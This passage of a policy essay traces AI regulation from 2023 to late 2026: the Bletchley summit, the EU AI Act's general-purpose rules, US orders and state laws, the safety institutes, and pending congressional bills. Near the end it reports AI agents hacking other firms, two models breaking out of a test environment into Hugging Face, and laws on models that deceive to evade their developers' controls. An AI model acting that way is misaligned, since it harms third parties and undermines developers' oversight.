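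The guest list partly supports this. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the American embassy, asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly patient to lose health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, similarly contrasts attention-grabbing headlines about extinction with more ordinary effects on journalism, film and public debate.

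CSIS counts nine countries at Bletchley, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, that belonged to none of the existing forums, so the summit was more inclusive of governments than those forums were. Delegates also discussed bias, job losses and concentrated economic power, and they judged that current systems did not present an existential risk. Fear of extinction helped bring governments to Bletchley, but they did not simply adopt that view of the technology.

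The summit probably influenced Washington as well. Biden signed the order two days before the summit opened, and the summit gave both governments an audience for their new institutes. Positive feedback would produce this sort of mutual reinforcement, but the order had been in preparation since at least July and might have come out that autumn anyway.

### European Union: filling a known gap

The European case has the longest history, and people who worked on the law disagree about how ChatGPT affected it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Companies that supplied a model for someone else's product would only have to cooperate with the product's maker. That made sense for a model trained for one task, but the risks of a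 general-purpose model do not depend on any single use.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and other critics pointed out the gap as early as the public consultation of August 2021. Uuk heads European policy at the institute, the organization behind the pause letter, and helped to shape the rules on general-purpose AI. This is therefore a participant's account, though the documents support most of it.

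The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, took up the question under successive presidencies. Uuk credits the Slovenian presidency with suggesting in November 2021 that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after the final deal, says the Slovenian text explicitly excluded it. Both accounts can be true, since a text has to name a category to exempt it. In 2022, the French presidency added a new title that extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can hardly have affected it.

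The Council's position was weak, though. It left the details of the duties to a later implementing act, partly because member states disagreed, and it let providers avoid those duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react. Its text of June 14, 2023 would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and summarize the copyrighted material used in training.

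Member states pushed back in the autumn, when Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final text. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also lists Spain among the objectors and describes general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects of the talks. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on May 21. The rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Act was later amended.

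The compromise has two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose unusual capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. Providers of these models, open-source or not, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

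The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest this by showing that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them. Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 and chose one that is a tenth of the American figure, so GPT-4 fell under the stricter European rules but outside the American reporting duty. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, counted eight models above the threshold in August 2024, based on outside estimates. They also found that most of the Act's 25 requirements for general-purpose AI are duties to disclose information, but only one involves disclosure to the public.

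Uuk argues that ChatGPT made an already known gap "politically impossible to ignore", and that the legislature adapted as it should. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting of the original proposal, is much less happy with the result. In a *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* interview summarized in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he blamed "enormous time pressure" and apocalyptic scenarios, including those raised by the pause letter. Lawmakers wanted to finish before their terms ended in spring 2024, so, on this account, they added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly complete law instead of starting a careful, separate process. Silicon Continent is a critic of the Act, and Mazzini now doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all.

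The two accounts disagree less about the facts than about whether the result was good. Uuk is right that the gap was known and that the Council had begun to fill it before ChatGPT. Some duties on general-purpose AI would probably have survived into the final law without ChatGPT. But this explains the upper tier poorly. The Council's text tied its duties to high-risk uses. Uuk calls Parliament's text of June 2023 a tiered regime, but Bommasani and colleagues, who advised the negotiators to adopt two tiers, found that it treated all providers equally. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the idea of a computing threshold entered the debate late, and a prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested one at 10^26. So the part of the Act that deals most directly with the dangers in the extinction statement seems to have come out of the debates of 2023, and Mazzini is right that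 it was a late addition. It is harder to say whether haste made it a bad one. A separate law might have been better designed, but it might also have come up for a vote after attention had faded.

### Did the easiest decisions come first?

If institutional friction explains the pattern, policies that needed less agreement should have arrived sooner.

| Policy | Who had to agree | Time after ChatGPT | Duties on developers |
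|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | White House and the companies | 8 months | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110 | The president | 11 months | Binding, reporting only |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 11 months | None |
| General-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 12 months to a deal, 18 to adoption | Binding from August 2025 |
| Comprehensive US statute | House, Senate and president | Not passed | None |

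This sequence is roughly what the theory would predict, but it offers only modest support. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues tested whether friction makes changes more uneven in size, not whether it makes them slower, and there are too few cases here to rule out other explanations. For example, Congress may have failed to act because its members disagreed about what a law should say, which would have been a problem under easier procedures too.

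The AI Act absorbed a new and contentious subject in only a year, which is fast for a statute covering 27 countries, but EU institutions had been working on the bill since April 2021. Negotiators were already meeting, an election deadline was approaching, and nobody wanted to lose the whole law over one chapter. Adding a chapter was therefore much easier than passing a new statute would have been. Friction seems to depend on how far along a proposal is as well as on the type of decision, which brings the theory closer to Kingdon's view that policy windows help people who already have a proposal ready. Biden's order had a similar advantage because it drew on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed 73 years earlier.

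In Britain, Sunak preferred not to introduce a bill on frontier models. The government had explained in its March White Paper that it wanted growth from AI and feared that early rules would discourage it. Institutional friction does not explain the lack of a bill, because Sunak's party had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons and a bill would have faced far fewer obstacles there than in Washington.

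## 2024 to December 2026: what lasted and what was reversed

Attention to AI stayed well above its level before 2023. Officials in Washington and at the international summits shifted their emphasis from safety to competitiveness in 2025, then partly shifted back in 2026. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the new government institutes and the EU's rules on general-purpose models survived.

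### Attention and the number of laws

HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI and society, counts AI laws, regulations and parliamentary debates every year. The table shows figures from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and growth rates calculated from them.

| Measure | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average yearly growth, 2016–2023 | Growth in 2024 |
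|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed by US states | 1 | 49 | 131 | 150 | 74% | 167% |
| US federal AI regulations | 1 | 25 | 59 | 58 | 58% | 136% |
| AI laws in 116 countries and territories | 1 | 30 | 40 | – | 63% | 33% |
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI in 75 countries and territories | about 200 | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | about 34% | 21% |

The two American series sped up sharply in 2024, while the two international ones slowed. The record year for AI laws worldwide was 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT was released.

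Even the American jump can be read as either steady exponential growth or a burst. The yearly number of state laws grew by an average of 75% a year between 2023 and 2025, almost exactly the earlier rate of 74%. But it rose by about seven laws a year up to 2023 and by about fifty a year afterwards. The earlier growth rate is also fragile, because a single extra law in 2016 would have lowered it to 58%.

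Kurtosis can't settle the matter because ten yearly totals give only nine yearly changes. The kurtosis of *n* values can't exceed *n* − 2 + 1/(*n* − 1), which is about 7.1 for nine values. A series reaches that maximum when eight changes are identical and one differs. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues found a kurtosis of 21.0 for American laws, but they pooled many policy topics. Nine yearly changes in AI laws could not produce a kurtosis that high, whatever their sizes.

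The counts also treat minor and major laws alike, and Stanford HAI warns that volume does not measure significance. The state series includes every enacted bill with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its text. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination and Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits government restrictions, each count once. The federal series includes Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's, so repealing a rule can add to the count of regulations.

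The clearest jump is in congressional attention. Witnesses at AI hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, then fell to 102 in 2025, a much smaller decline than Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, and that of nonprofits and others from 26% to 38%, while government officials' share fell from 35% to 10%. Outsiders entered the debate, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but companies also entered it.

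Congress passed few laws in response. Members proposed 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, and only four passed in 2024.

### From safety to competitiveness

Resistance to AI regulation began before Trump returned to office. In March 2024, India told companies to get government approval before launching new models. Entrepreneurs and investors objected, and the government dropped the requirement within a month. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of frontier models before release and let the state's attorney general sue companies over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that its standards were excessive.

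Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. So the defeat of the stronger bill seems to have helped a weaker one pass, though SB 53 still created enforceable duties for developers.

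The federal reversal was quicker. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and on January 23 issued an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The new order required agencies to suspend or rescind earlier actions that conflicted with its policy. Low institutional friction helps explain the speed, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order as easily as the predecessor issued it.

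In February 2025, France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit and called it the AI Action Summit rather than a safety summit. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the US and UK refused. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, international meetings moved from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. It also finds growing agreement that developers of frontier models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The official image of AI had changed more than ideas about what a modest law should contain.

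Congress then considered blocking state AI regulation. In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee tied a proposed ten-year moratorium on it to federal broadband money, apparently to keep the moratorium within the rules for budget bills (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1. In December, Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and linked some federal funding to states' cooperation. It exempted child safety, data centers and states' own purchasing. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

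The image of AI as dangerous also persisted in the states. After a widely reported teenage suicide linked to an AI companion, California required operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah had already regulated mental health chatbots. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. Biden's order had included this danger, and two states had it in statute after the federal government dropped it.

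### Europe: the newer rules held better than the older ones

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), they postponed the rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. They also added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people who have not consented. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

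This outcome is surprising because the high-risk rules were the center of the Commission's proposal of April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, whereas negotiators added much of the chapter on general-purpose models in 2023. If the chapter had been only a product of panic, it should have been easier to postpone. Part of the explanation is probably administrative. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had named a contact point to the Commission by March 2026. The Commission's AI Office enforces the model rules alone. The duties on model providers had also applied since August 2025, which left less to postpone.

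The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

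Enforcement has been active but cautious:

- **August.** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes this as the end of a very cooperative period. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such providers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
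- **October.** The AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
- **November.** The Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. They urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

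No fines had been issued by late November, so it is too early to tell how much the powers will change companies' behavior. But the general-purpose rules come closest to meeting both parts of the threshold proposed earlier. They bind developers, and they survived a period when European governments worried more about competitiveness than about safety. That period was only a partial test of whether the rules will last, because attention to AI risk never faded for long.

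### The institutes and the case for waiting

Baumgartner and Jones expect new institutions to outlast the enthusiasm that created them, and so far the institutes have. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for technology and AI infrastructure, but kept the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute survived the revocation of Biden's order and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both new names drop the word "safety", which fits the change in the policy image. The EU AI Office, which the Commission set up in May 2024 with over 140 staff, kept its name and gained powers.

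The American institute, CAISI, has the weakest legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft that would establish it by statute. Without such a law, a later administration could close the institute fairly easily.

Writing in Tech Policy Press in December 2024, Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works on AI policy, had drawn a strategic lesson from the institutes. He argued that safety advocates had used the policy window of 2022–24 too early and on the wrong things. Because the most harmful capabilities did not exist yet, advocates had to ask for rules that imposed burdens at once and brought benefits later, if at all. They justified these rules by citing vivid dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models added little to that risk.

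Advocates also made enemies. In Europe they ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked, and in California the fight over SB 1047 united opponents who could quickly organize again. Institutes met little resistance and built expertise. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on founding, funding and protecting them, so that trusted officials could recommend rules once the dangers were more concrete. Leicht conceded that this advice works less well if serious dangers arrive without smaller warnings first.

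The American record mostly supports Leicht. The order and SB 1047 failed, CAISI survived, and more concrete warnings arrived in 2026. But Leicht was too pessimistic about binding rules elsewhere. Leicht called the reach of the AI Act "doubtful", yet its rules on models were ready when the incidents came. The AI Office could demand answers only because a law required companies to give them. SB 53 also fits the argument poorly, since it grew partly out of SB 1047, which Leicht counted as an outright failure. And the opposition, though organized, failed to get its moratorium through the Senate.

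Nobody can know whether a later campaign would have achieved more. Still, treating rules and institutions as alternatives seems too simple, because the strongest of the three bodies is the one with a statute to enforce.

### Was there a second burst in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

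On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) called this a drastic change. The review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

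Then, in July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did:

- It was sudden.
- It was rare at the time, although by September CBS News was calling an Anthropic incident "the fourth of its kind".
- It did actual harm, whereas ChatGPT had only shown a capability.
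- The harm fell on an identifiable company and the developers who rely on it.
- Policymakers and the public seem to have learned of it at about the same time.

The break-in meets the last condition less clearly. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post or did not reach Parliament. In either case, OpenAI knew first and could prepare its account, as it could with the release of ChatGPT.

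A better fit did not clearly produce more policy. Trump's order came before the break-in and followed Mythos, which, like ChatGPT, was a company's announcement of a capability. The EU had set the August date for its new powers years earlier, so the incidents did not give the AI Office its authority to ask questions, though they seem to have influenced what it asked.

The timing in Congress is similar. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It came from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released about seven weeks earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The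 draft was public before the break-in, though the incident may have helped the bill along.

Attention rose further in September. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treats their push as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators expected none of these proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

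By December 4, three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would test models | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Trahan (Democrat) |
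| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organizations | Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside companies | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

The MONITOR Act revives the licensing idea that Altman put to the Senate in May 2023. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

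The position on state laws changed even more. According to the think tank FAI, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The December proposals came only 17 months after the Senate dropped the ten-year moratorium, and none of them would override stronger state laws. But bipartisan support had narrowed. Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

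The White House has moved beyond its June order. Its AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing in effect formalizes the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies find the "voluntary" review hard to refuse. But because that approach rests on presidential pressure, it is as easy to reverse as Biden's order was.

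A statute would be harder to undo, and Congress may become more likely to pass one. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Trump could still veto any bill it passes.
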